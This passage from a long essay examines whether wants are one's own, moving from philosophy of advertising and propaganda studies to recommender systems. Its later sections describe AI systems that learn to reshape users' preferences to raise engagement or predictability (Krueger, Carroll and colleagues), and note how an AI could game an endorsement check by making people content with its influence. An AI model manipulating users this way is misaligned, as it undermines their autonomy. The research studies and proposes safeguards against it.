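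Crisp used the same idea to separate education from brainwashing. A student can learn that her teachers gave her a belief and still think it is true, while a victim of brainwashing could not keep the belief after accepting an explanation of how it was produced. This seems better than Arrington's distinction, since a school that tried to arrange every condition for its pupils to understand fractions would not be brainwashing them. Crisp's distinction is also close to Christman's later test.

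Crisp is less convincing about how much advertising this condemns. If some people say they don't mind being manipulated, he answers that they may lack a desire they ought to have, and that lacking it is evidence of profound manipulation. As with Marcuse's false needs, it is then hard to see how a contented customer could reply. Crisp also wrote that persuasive advertising can sell anything regardless of quality, but the failure of Ford's Edsel gives us reason to doubt this. The ice cream case, which both philosophers cite, is almost certainly fiction. Aylsworth reports that nobody has replicated the cinema experiment, and that James Vicary, the researcher behind the story, has been accused of falsifying his data.

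Vaidya, in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, draws out a consequence of Crisp's view. Someone who freely buys a product knowing that it pollutes is responsible for the pollution, but perhaps not if advertising overrode the buyer's autonomy. Most people would hold the dentist responsible for her car's exhaust, which suggests they think the coastal-road films left her able to decide. They might judge a child who had seen a thousand commercials for sweets differently.

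Arrington and Crisp disagreed partly about how often advertising works in ways that buyers would reject, and neither had any measurements. Crisp has the better philosophical argument, because a buyer's satisfaction doesn't show that the buyer would accept how the want arose. Arrington may still be right about ordinary advertising, if most of it is as weak as he supposed.

### The regress problem

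All these tests rely on the person's judgement of her own wants, which others may also have influenced. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising sells a whole way of life along with particular goods. If the dentist has learned from advertising that successful people deserve beautiful things, she will approve of wanting the car. We could ask whether she wants to have that attitude, but advertising may have influenced that answer too, and the same problem arises for every further check, without end.

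Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself to a desire so wholeheartedly that further questions have no point. This ends the series, but the most thoroughly indoctrinated people are often the most wholehearted. Dworkin also required procedural independence, meaning that nobody has manipulated the person's reflection on her desires. This rules out a want that a hypnotist implants along with approval of it. But we then have to say which influences on reflection count as manipulation, which is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

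Christman's conditions have a similar difficulty, because the person who judges a want's history also has a history. Christman's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is not clear that looking at history avoids the problems of the endorsement test.

Bernard Berofsky and Diana Meyers avoid the regress by basing autonomy on a set of abilities, such as thinking critically and responding to reasons. These abilities don't require endorsement by a higher-order desire, and we can observe them to some extent. For example, we can see whether the dentist loses interest in the car when she learns that its gearbox usually fails after three years, and whether she can seriously consider working three days a week when a friend describes doing so. She might use these abilities well even though advertisers gave her both the want and the pride she takes in it.

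A person can reason well about cars and still never question a life organised around buying them. Andrew Sneddon therefore argued that autonomy also requires openness to other ways of living, which he thought advertising reduces. Anne Cunningham replied that, by his standard, devout Catholics and nearly everybody who doesn't dwell on the meaning of life would not count as autonomous. Aylsworth thinks this partly misreads Sneddon, since autonomy comes in degrees and people can adopt an ideology autonomously.

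The regress rules out only a standpoint that nobody has influenced. An objector who insists on such a standpoint has the same difficulty as Marcuse, who formed his standards in the society he criticised. The ability to reconsider one's wants is a more practical measure, and it is much the same as what Dewey and Disch wanted from politics. People can have more or less of this ability, and outside influence can strengthen or weaken it, so whether a want is one's own can be a matter of degree.

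### Lewis and the conditioners

The discussion so far has concerned the wants of adults who can answer back. In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), a set of lectures on education given for the University of Durham, the English scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis considered people who don't exist yet. In the last lecture, he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is in practice some people's power over others. He argued that earlier generations also have this power over later ones, because they decide their descendants' way of life and values.

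Lewis imagined an age with enough control over heredity and education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Later generations would have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. Only a few people in that age would hold this power, so the conquest of nature would mean the rule of "a few hundreds of men" over billions. Lewis called these rulers the conditioners.

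Parents and teachers have always tried to influence children's values. Lewis thought they differed from the conditioners because they believed themselves bound by the same moral law they taught, which he called the Tao and thought most cultures shared. He compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would regard values as something to manufacture, and would treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chicks, for purposes the chicks know nothing about. He concluded that ruling without tyranny requires a belief in objective value.

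The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this argument in his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man* because people who build advanced AI might come to hold something like the conditioners' power. He objects that Lewis has given no reason to believe in an objective morality, only a reason to fear its absence. He adds that even if there were true values, it would still be wrong to hold people down and rewrite their brains until they accepted them.

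Carlsmith also denies that people are less free if somebody else chose their values. He imagines that he can create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob, knowing that Bob will use it to make joy. Bob still thinks it over and chooses for himself, with nobody threatening him, and he has the same abilities he would have had if chance had produced him. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain would be quite different, because Alice already has values and doesn't want anyone to change them.

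Carlsmith thinks that when we influence people who already exist, it matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into and can decline. He also distinguishes between methods, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI system by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. Respecting what someone already wants doesn't help us decide how to influence a small child, who has few settled values. A parent who teaches a child to share can't first find out whether the child is selfish at heart, since there may be no fact about it yet.

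These replies succeed against Lewis's claim that influence without objective morality must be tyranny, but they don't remove his worry about power. Bob's love of joy would probably pass all the tests. He endorses it, he need not object to learning why he exists, and he didn't settle for it for lack of anything better. Yet Carlsmith decided what the machine would make before Bob was born. Carlsmith himself regards a dictator filling the future with happy, loyal copies of himself as an example of tyranny.

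So a want can be a person's own even when someone else is steering, as with Ingham's autocrat if his adviser could make him want any policy. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar make the related point that the worst problems with automated influence concern power across a whole society.

### When deliberate shaping might be legitimate

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to set conditions under which that influence is acceptable. They note that many institutions already shape people's wants on purpose. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. Few of us think a smoker's craving deserves as much respect as her wish to quit.

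Their model describes a person at each moment by the state of the world around her, her preferences and her beliefs. All of these can change with what the AI does and how its designers have it present things. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** It doesn't build up too much conflict between her passing wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
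- **Reflective endorsement:** When she looks back at the end of the period, she doesn't strongly wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** Her preferences stay fairly close to what they would have been under a comparison policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The factual errors behind her preferences are not expected to grow.
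- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open.

The second limit resembles the endorsement test and shares its weakness. The person looks back with her final preferences, which the AI has helped to form, so an AI could satisfy the limit by making her thoroughly content with its influence. The last limit offers some protection against adaptive preferences. None of the five directly addresses Christman's question of whether she would accept the way her wants changed if she knew about it. The limit on factual errors wouldn't stop the dentist's advertisements, since a film of a car on a coastal road need not contain a false statement.

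Bounded influence is therefore the main protection against an AI that makes people approve of whatever it does to them. If θ stands for a person's preferences, the gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = distance between (average θ with the AI) and (average θ under the comparison policy).

The gap must never exceed a maximum, and its sum over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*. Suppose the dentist's interest in luxury cars, scored from 0 to 1, stays at 0.30 under the comparison policy, while a shopping assistant raises it to 0.35 in the first week and keeps it there. The gap is 0.05 every week, so a budget of 1 runs out after twenty weeks. Even a small change uses up the budget if it lasts, whether it is a love of opera or a craving for cars. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, which could reach the maximum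 in a single week.

They leave others to choose the distance measure, the budget and the comparison policy, and say that each choice involves a moral judgement. They also concede that comparing the AI with no intervention works badly where someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because a helpful AI might need to change them substantially.

Kanwal and Tran recognise that the problem gets harder when many people influence one another, but their limits apply to one person at a time. A company could keep every user within those limits and still move a hundred million people slightly in the same direction, which might be enough to decide an election.

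## 1980 to 2021: what studies measured about advertising and propaganda

Galbraith, Hayek, Arrington and Crisp argued about the power of advertising without measuring it. Economists and political scientists have since measured the effects of advertising and propaganda many times. Their results matter most for the radical version of the objection, which holds that people's wants come from the system alone. If that were true, people who had seen a lot of advertising or propaganda should want noticeably different things from similar people who had seen little.

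The effects of advertising and propaganda are hard to measure because persuaders choose their audiences and timing. An ice cream company that advertises in June will sell more that month, but it would have done so anyway. The better studies therefore look for people who saw more or less advertising or propaganda for reasons unrelated to what they already wanted, such as hills that blocked a television signal.

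### Total advertising and total spending

Galbraith thought advertising raised the total amount people wanted to consume, while many economists thought rival advertisements largely cancelled each other out. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee tested these views in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (1980), using quarterly American data from 1956 to 1975. A correlation alone proves little about whether advertising raises spending, because many firms set their advertising budgets as a share of sales and so advertise more when customers buy more.

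The three economists used a test that Granger had devised, based on the idea that a cause should help to predict its effect. If advertising drives spending, past advertising and past spending together should predict next quarter's spending better than past spending alone. They built their models on the first sixty quarters, then used them to forecast each of the last twenty.

Adding past advertising cut the average squared error of the spending forecasts by about 5%, which could easily have been chance. Adding past spending cut the error of the advertising forecasts by 26%. Even that result was statistically rather weak, with a significance level of about 9% when economists usually require 5%. It is consistent with firms advertising more because people have been buying more.

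Advertising and spending did move together within a single quarter, but the test can't show which came first. Ashley and colleagues thought it implausible that advertising would raise spending for a few weeks and then have no further effect. An earlier study by the economists Taylor and Weiserbs used annual figures and reached the opposite conclusion. But most of the effect of advertising on sales, and of sales on advertising budgets, happens within a year, so it is hard to tell from annual figures which causes which.

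The economist Ernst Berndt later criticised the 1980 study for combining seasonally adjusted advertising figures with unadjusted spending figures. Ashley and colleagues had noticed this mismatch and expected it to make advertising look more influential than it was, so correcting it would probably not support Galbraith's argument.

In a footnote that supports his case more, they warn that their methods were poorly suited to detecting very long-run effects, such as those that work through "induced cultural change". If decades of advertising had led Americans to want more of everything, they would have spent more in every quarter, whether or not firms had advertised heavily in the quarter before, and the test would have missed the effect.

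### Television across the Iron Curtain

For more than three decades before reunification in 1990, most East Germans could pick up West German television. About a tenth could not, because they lived too far from the transmitters or in valleys such as the one around Dresden. In a survey of young people, 68% of those in the district of Dresden said they never watched Western television, compared with fewer than 2% in the district of Cottbus.

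East German television carried no advertising until shortly before reunification, so only people with a Western signal saw commercials. These were for products they generally couldn't buy, from companies that weren't trying to reach East Germans and so hadn't picked them for their tastes.

Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared the two groups once the same goods were on sale to both. They used a 1993 national survey of household spending that covered 9,305 East German households, 1,270 of them in places that had received no Western signal. If advertising creates a general appetite for goods, the households that had been able to watch it should have earned more, saved less or borrowed more to buy things. Bursztyn and Cantoni found no significant difference in any of these, and their estimate for total spending was precise enough to rule out an increase of more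 than about 2%.

For every extra minute a day that West German television had advertised a category of goods in the 1980s, households with a signal spent about 1.5% more on that category than households without one. Body-care products had received nearly three minutes a day, and households with a signal spent about 4.4% more on them. Total spending was much the same, so households with a signal must have spent less on things that television had advertised less.

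Robert Solow had doubted that advertising could move much money between broad classes of goods or from saving to spending. The East German results support him on saving and spending but are evidence against him on classes of goods. They also weaken the claim that advertising only moves customers between brands of the same product, such as detergent.

By 1998 the effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its earlier size, and Bursztyn and Cantoni could no longer distinguish it from zero. The gap between the groups may have narrowed because the effect of the old commercials wore off. But all of East Germany had received Western television since 1990, so people around Dresden may instead have acquired the tastes that others already had.

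The finding about total spending is open to a similar doubt. By 1993 both groups had lived with Western advertising for over two years. Bursztyn and Cantoni say they can't tell whether exposure never affected total spending, whether the effect had already faded, or whether households had no means of spending more. People without a signal may also have picked up wants from any relatives and workmates who had one, a route Galbraith considered passive.

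The result about categories is not completely secure either. It disappears when only places near the edge of reception are compared. Bursztyn and Cantoni reasonably explain this by noting that many households just inside the edge could hardly watch Western television. But that also means the most closely matched comparison can't confirm the result.

### What one more commercial is worth

Economists usually measure the effect of advertising by its elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when advertising rises by 1%. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated this elasticity for 288 established brands of American packaged goods, using weekly sales in 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014.

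Brands buy most of their television time in bulk, well in advance, and later fill in with whatever slots stations have left, so the number of people in a given city who see a commercial in a given week is partly accidental. Shapiro and his colleagues relied on this variation to compare sales in the same store at times of heavier and lighter advertising, after allowing for prices, the season and national trends.

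The median elasticity was 0.014. Suppose a coffee brand sells $340 million a year at retail and spends $10 million on television commercials, which is roughly typical of the sample. If it spends 10% more on commercials, or $1 million, its sales rise by about 10 × 0.014 = 0.14%, or $476,000, including later purchases. If 30 cents of each dollar is profit for the manufacturer, the brand earns an extra $142,800, about $857,000 less than the extra advertising cost.

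Shapiro and colleagues found something close to this in practice. In a typical week, more than 80% of brands would have made more money by not advertising that week, if their advertising in other weeks had stayed the same. Only about a third made more money with their whole advertising schedule than they would have by never advertising, though the estimates for more than half of the brands were too uncertain to show whether they gained or lost.

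Two thirds of the elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were clearly positive, and 7% were clearly negative. Before adjusting for stores, seasons and trends, the median was 0.030, so roughly half of the apparent effect came from firms advertising where and when people were going to buy more anyway. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets and got almost the same median as the adjusted one.

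Earlier estimates had been much higher. Reviews that pooled published studies put the average elasticity above 0.15. In a set of 1980s experiments that showed different commercials to different households, the average for established products was 0.05. Estimates from published studies may be higher partly because researchers and journals prefer to report clear effects. Shapiro and his colleagues also think television advertising may have become less effective since the 1980s.

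These results weaken a point that Joshua Gans had counted in Galbraith's favour, which is that businesses are willing to keep paying for advertising. Shapiro and his colleagues suggest that managers may not want to discover that their campaigns lose money, and may trust the conventional wisdom that advertising works, or analyses that ignore why sales were rising. The researchers' conversations with managers suggested that all of these contribute to the continued spending.

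The study also gives little support to the theory that rival advertisements cancel each other out. If advertising mostly moved customers between two detergent makers, more advertising by one should reduce the other's sales. Among these brands, the effect of the leading competitor's advertising on a brand's sales varied widely but centred on zero.

### What everybody shares

The elasticities make it hard to believe that an established company can make people want its product just by advertising it more. They are much weaker evidence about what a whole commercial culture does to people, because the study measures departures from each store's usual sales. If seventy years of commercials have made cola the normal drink at an American barbecue, that effect is already part of usual sales, and the study attributes none of it to advertising.

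The study also measures only short-term effects. Its main model assumes that a commercial loses 10% of its remaining effect each week, so half is gone in under seven weeks, and that no effect is left after a year. The results hold up under other assumptions about the weekly rate, but none of these versions would detect a taste that takes ten years to form. The study covered established brands, so its findings may not apply to new products, which people may not know about without advertising.

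A better test of Galbraith's claim would compare two similar populations, one of which had lived for a generation without a commercial culture. The East German comparison is about the closest anyone has come, but the isolated group was a small minority that soon received the same commercials as everyone else. So these studies have not ruled out a large, slow effect on what people want.

Any effect on spending is limited, because a household can't spend more for long unless it earns more or saves less. Advertising could still have made people willing to work longer hours, which would matter a good deal to Galbraith's argument about private goods and free time. None of the three advertising studies was designed to measure long-run changes in how much people choose to work.

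### German radio before and after January 1933

Schumpeter thought voters were much easier to fool than shoppers, so one might expect propaganda to work better than advertising. German radio offers an unusually good test because control of it changed suddenly while the transmitters stayed in place.

Before 1929, German stations mostly avoided politics. The Weimar government then introduced political news slanted in its own favour and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the radio and used it in the campaign for the election five weeks later. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared voting across more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker reception.

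Radio had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when it was still apolitical. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, and the researchers estimate that they would have won 22.3% without the government's broadcasts. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without their own broadcasts. The effect reversed after the Nazis took control of radio, so lasting differences between districts with good and poor reception are unlikely to explain it.

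Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The estimate only partly supports his claim. Three percentage points is about a quarter of what the party gained between November 1932 and March 1933, which is a lot for five weeks of broadcasting. But the party would have won far more votes than any rival without the broadcasts, and it was also arresting opponents, breaking up their meetings and closing their newspapers.

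Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of the audience that a message convinced to act differently. They estimated 36.8% for the government's message against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' message in 1933. Earlier researchers had estimated 12% for Fox News in the United States. The German rates depend on the assumption that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. They also differ partly because it is easier to talk someone out of voting for a party than into it. Despite its 36.8% persuasion rate, the government's message moved the national result by only four points because many Germans had no radio, and most who did would not have voted for the Nazis anyway.

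The effect on party membership was much larger. The researchers credit radio with 58% of new members in the first months of Nazi control. But joining the ruling party could protect a person's job, and listeners may have learned from the broadcasts mainly that the Nazis were in charge and likely to stay.

To measure antisemitism under the dictatorship, Adena and her colleagues counted deportations of Jews up to 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbours, and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, towns with better radio reception had more of both. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly from attacks on Jews during the Black Death in 1348–50. In towns where Jews had lived at that time without such attacks, better reception reduced both deportations and letters.

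This is hard to explain if the broadcasts only told people they could now persecute Jews without punishment, since that would not have made anyone less willing to do so. Some listeners must have responded to the message itself, and their response depended on attitudes that had formed in their towns long before radio existed. The government had nearly complete control of broadcasting by then but still could not produce the same opinion everywhere.

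### Elections and censorship

Persuasion has often had less effect in competitive elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments from the United States in which campaigns contacted some voters but not other, similar voters. Their best estimate was that visits, calls, letters and advertisements had zero effect on which candidate people chose.

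Some early contact did change people's minds, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns also had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) later found that television advertising changes some votes, and more of them in elections for lower offices than for president. Persuasion seems to work best on people who have little else to base their choice on, which is roughly what Lippmann and Schumpeter expected.

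These experiments measure the effect of one more leaflet or visit when both sides are already campaigning and voters have known the parties for years. They can't show why someone became a Republican or what made a particular issue seem important. Ingham's point about competition also applies, since voters may hear from both campaigns and end up with the views they started with.

Censorship removes competing sources of information. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed a sample of about 1,800 for eighteen months. Access alone had almost no effect, because most students didn't use it to read foreign news about Chinese politics. When the researchers encouraged some of them to read it, many continued after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes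 changed substantially, and the changes lasted.

The students' lack of interest looks like one of Elster's adaptive preferences. The state had apparently influenced whether students wanted information as well as which information they could get. Ordinary studies of persuasion would miss this kind of influence, because no message persuaded anyone. It was also fairly easy to undo, since a few months of encouragement revived an interest that years of censorship had kept low.

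Beijing's university students are hardly typical of China, and people who grew up with less education or fewer foreign contacts might have responded differently.

### Soap operas and life under communism

Entertainment can change people without anyone trying to persuade them. From the 1960s the Brazilian network Rede Globo broadcast soap operas whose heroines mostly had one child or none, at a time when many Brazilian women had five or six. The network reached different parts of the country in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, compared births in places that had the signal with births in places that did not yet have it.

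Women who could receive the network were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in those areas were also more likely to name children after characters in the programmes. Television explains only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility, which roughly halved between 1970 and 1991. Still, having a child is one of the most serious choices people make, so a 5% change is more impressive here than in spending on a household product.

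These women's preferences about family size were partly endogenous but not manufactured, since the network wanted viewers and had no obvious commercial interest in how many children the women had. The women's basic wants may not have changed. The programmes may only have shown them that a small family was possible and respectable, and some may already have wanted one.

Whole political systems seem to affect attitudes for longer. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that the state should provide for people who are sick, old or out of work. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at that rate it would take one to two generations to disappear.

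Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the regions that became East Germany already differed from the rest of Germany before the war. For example, they had a larger working class and more support for left-wing parties. Millions of people also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism had more reason to go. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found therefore probably predates the regime or results from who stayed. The convergence after 1990 is harder to explain this way, and suggests that living under different institutions did change what people wanted from the state.

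Commercials and institutions seem to shape preferences at quite different speeds. Advertising had a small effect on what East Germans bought, and within eight years that effect had either disappeared or spread to everyone. Their views about what a government owes its citizens were still distinctive long after the East German state ended. The two studies measured different things in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Bowles's view that work and everyday dealings shape preferences at least as much as deliberate persuasion does.

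### Are people hard to persuade?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than critics of propaganda suppose. If humans had evolved to believe whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them, and listeners would eventually have done better to ignore everyone. Since people do communicate and benefit from it, they must be reasonably good at judging what to believe. Mercier thinks they check a message against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He concludes that mass persuasion mostly fails, and that when it appears to succeed, the message usually matches what people were already inclined to accept.

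Much of the evidence fits Mercier's view. Most established brands get little from extra television commercials, American campaigns rarely change votes in general elections, and Nazi radio worked best where antisemitism was already common. But government broadcasts in 1930 seem to have turned a considerable number of listeners away from the Nazis, and the Beijing students changed their opinions when they read news that contradicted what they had learned at school. Mercier could reply that these people were less gullible because they had good reasons to change their minds, though they would still be persuadable.

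A greater difficulty is that people can only check a message against beliefs they already have, and earlier messages may have shaped those beliefs. A boy who grows up hearing that Jews are dangerous will later find antisemitic broadcasts plausible, and his caution will make him distrust anyone who argues against the prejudice. Vigilance also works less well against influences that don't look like arguments. A soap opera can affect how many children viewers want without making any claim about family size, and censorship removes information without giving people a message to question.

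Mercier has a fairly good answer to this too, which is that much of what people learn from their surroundings is sensible. An East German who had relied on the state for a job, a flat and a nursery place had practical reasons to value it, even without propaganda. But the objection is about people's independence rather than their intelligence. A want can be a reasonable response to institutions that somebody else designed and still be a product of them.

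So Mercier's case is strong against manufactured demand and much weaker against endogenous preferences in general. This distinction does little to support the radical claim that the system alone produces wants, because slow influences have not produced everything rulers wanted either. The East German state ran the schools, the newspapers and its own television for forty years. Its citizens came out of this with a lasting belief in public provision, but about two thirds of the young people who could receive Western television watched it every day, and in 1989 popular protest helped bring down the regime.

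Rede Globo, Goebbels and the coffee brand were also limited because each sent much the same message to everyone within reach and learned its effects slowly, if at all. Shapiro and colleagues mention that advertisers might get better returns from television that could show different commercials to different households. By the time they wrote this, software on the internet had for years been choosing what each person saw and recording their response.

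## Since 2010: recommender systems that change the people they learn from

A recommender system is software that chooses what appears on the home page of a video site, in the feed of a social network or among the suggestions in an online shop, usually by predicting what each user will click, watch or buy. It can show each of a million people a different screen and record their responses within seconds.

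### The loop

Suppose a woman called Nadia opens a video app every evening after dinner.

1. From what she and similar users watched before, the system estimates how likely she is to click on each video it could show her.
2. It puts the likeliest ones at the top of her screen.
3. It records what she clicks, how long she watches and what she ignores.
4. The company retrains the system on these records, and the retrained version makes the next estimates.

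Nadia could only click on what the system had shown her, so the records reflect its choices as well as her tastes. Perhaps she watched a dozen football videos last month because they were at the top of the screen, and now cares who wins the league. If so, the retrained system will correctly estimate that she likes football, but its data will include an interest that it caused.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give a psychological explanation for this. Preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and produces new preferences. They add that companies have largely abandoned systems that also use people's stated ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. That makes commercial sense, but it removes one of the few ways Nadia could have told the company she wanted less football.

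### Why a predictable viewer is worth more

To see what a system could gain from changing her, suppose the app shows Nadia one video each evening. She wants either gardening or football, and the app can't tell which. At first she wants gardening on 60% of evenings and football on 40%. Watching gardening doesn't change these odds, but each evening of football raises the chance that she wants football the next evening by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 90%.

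Over 30 evenings, showing only gardening gets 18 clicks on average, and showing only football gets about 16. Over 100 evenings, gardening gets 60 and football about 77. Football gets fewer clicks at first because she mostly doesn't want it, and it takes 41 evenings to catch up. After that it keeps gaining, because it now matches her mood on nine evenings in ten.

Nobody has to plan this. An engineer who tells the system to maximise clicks over 100 evenings may never have thought about football. The system doesn't need a concept of preference either, because it can test different sequences on many users and repeat those that got more clicks. A system that maximised only each evening's clicks would have kept showing Nadia gardening. But if she had started with a slight preference for football, it would have shown her football every night and changed her just as much by accident.

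Nadia might not complain, because by the end of the 100 evenings she gets what she is in the mood for more often than she did at the beginning.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this process auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender system scored on accuracy can improve its score by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Such shifts can also be good. A working collision alarm makes many of its own predictions false because it prompts drivers to brake.

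Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive hidden if the training method keeps a system from learning to act on it. A method that rewards only immediate results should hide the incentive to change users, since the benefit comes later. The researchers asked whether engineers could accidentally expose that incentive.

In one test, a system chose each round whether to give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to care only about the current round, so it should always have refused, and with ordinary training it did. Then they trained many copies at once and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the sacrifice, because copies that happened to make it had higher scores by the time they were compared, and so survived. A common method called Q-learning failed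 the test in three of five runs even without this selection.

A company that runs several versions of its feed for some months and keeps the one with the highest engagement is doing something similar by hand. Each version may be designed only for short-term results, but the company chooses between them based on results over months.

The researchers also simulated a news site. Whenever the system put a topic first, the reader's interest in it grew, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selecting among twenty copies produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader was left. A site can therefore raise its accuracy by driving away the people it predicts badly, even if nobody changes their mind.

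Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each copy between separate groups of readers, so that it could not benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. They built the influence on readers into the simulation, so their results show what training does when a system can influence readers, but not how much influence real news sites have.

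### Measuring the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that before releasing a new system, companies estimate how it would change its users. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a different system.

The researchers tested this on artificial users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with what they expected to see, much as Elster's fox gives up on the grapes. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a system would gain by shifting users toward those preferences.

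A system trained for long-run engagement drove most users into one narrow range of preferences. A short-sighted system moved users the same way, but less far. The long-run system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the long-run system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

The researchers then changed the long-run system's objective so that it also had to score well by users' starting preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by starting preferences rose to 6.21. A company that depends on advertising may not accept a 30% loss in engagement, though real users' preferences might be harder to change and the loss might be smaller.

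The random feed was meant to show how people would change "naturally", without a recommender. The comparison is useful, but a random feed is hardly a natural condition, because a person without a feed would hear about things from friends, newspapers and shops, which all have their own influence.

### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Even a perfect forecast of how Nadia will change wouldn't tell the company whether to go ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. Showing him one counts as −100 by his present preferences, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further video at +100. The second video cancels the loss, and from the third onwards the system comes out ahead. They proved, for a simple class of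 cases in which preference changes are permanent, that a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person who would be easier to satisfy afterwards.

A short-sighted system will also use misleading headlines that win a click today but lose the user's trust next month, which is one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons. So the researchers compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

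| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they approve afterwards |
| Their preferences at the start | The system can preserve an early mistake indefinitely |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on those, and may still influence them badly |
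| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| Their preferences at the next step only | It may use clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| All the preferences they could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

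Long-run recommender systems come closest to the first objective, because a click reflects what someone wants when they click. Fisher and McGowan's method for judging advertising also resembles this objective, since they judged each situation by the tastes people had at the time. The last objective is the cautious rule the city's advisers could have used for the tram, and it has the same drawback.

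A system that serves a person's original wishes can fail in two ways. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he begins to lose interest. The second failure follows from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it.

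Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics stays the same if the conspiracy videos are replaced with piano lessons that a child resents for a month and then loves, although most people would then want the system to persist. Economists had this difficulty with demand curves, which look the same whether an advertisement taught people something or embarrassed them. The researchers conclude that a single correct objective may not exist, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

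### Change, permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change, as well as about the result. Nadia might be glad to love football and still object to how she came to love it. Christman's history test for autonomy relies on the same possibility.

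They direct this partly at a common defence of "nudges", small changes in how a website or shop presents its options. Defenders say a nudge influences only what people do and leaves them free to choose otherwise. This defence is incomplete if behaviour produces preferences, because a nudge may then also change what people want next time. Franklin and his co-authors look for signs of manipulation by considering whether a technique bypasses a person's capacity to reflect, and whether it serves the designer's interests at the person's expense.

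Their scheme sorts clear cases well. It helps less with the case of Nadia, who can see every video title, can turn the app off, and was never deceived. They call for a new science of preference partly because nobody yet knows how strong most of these effects are.

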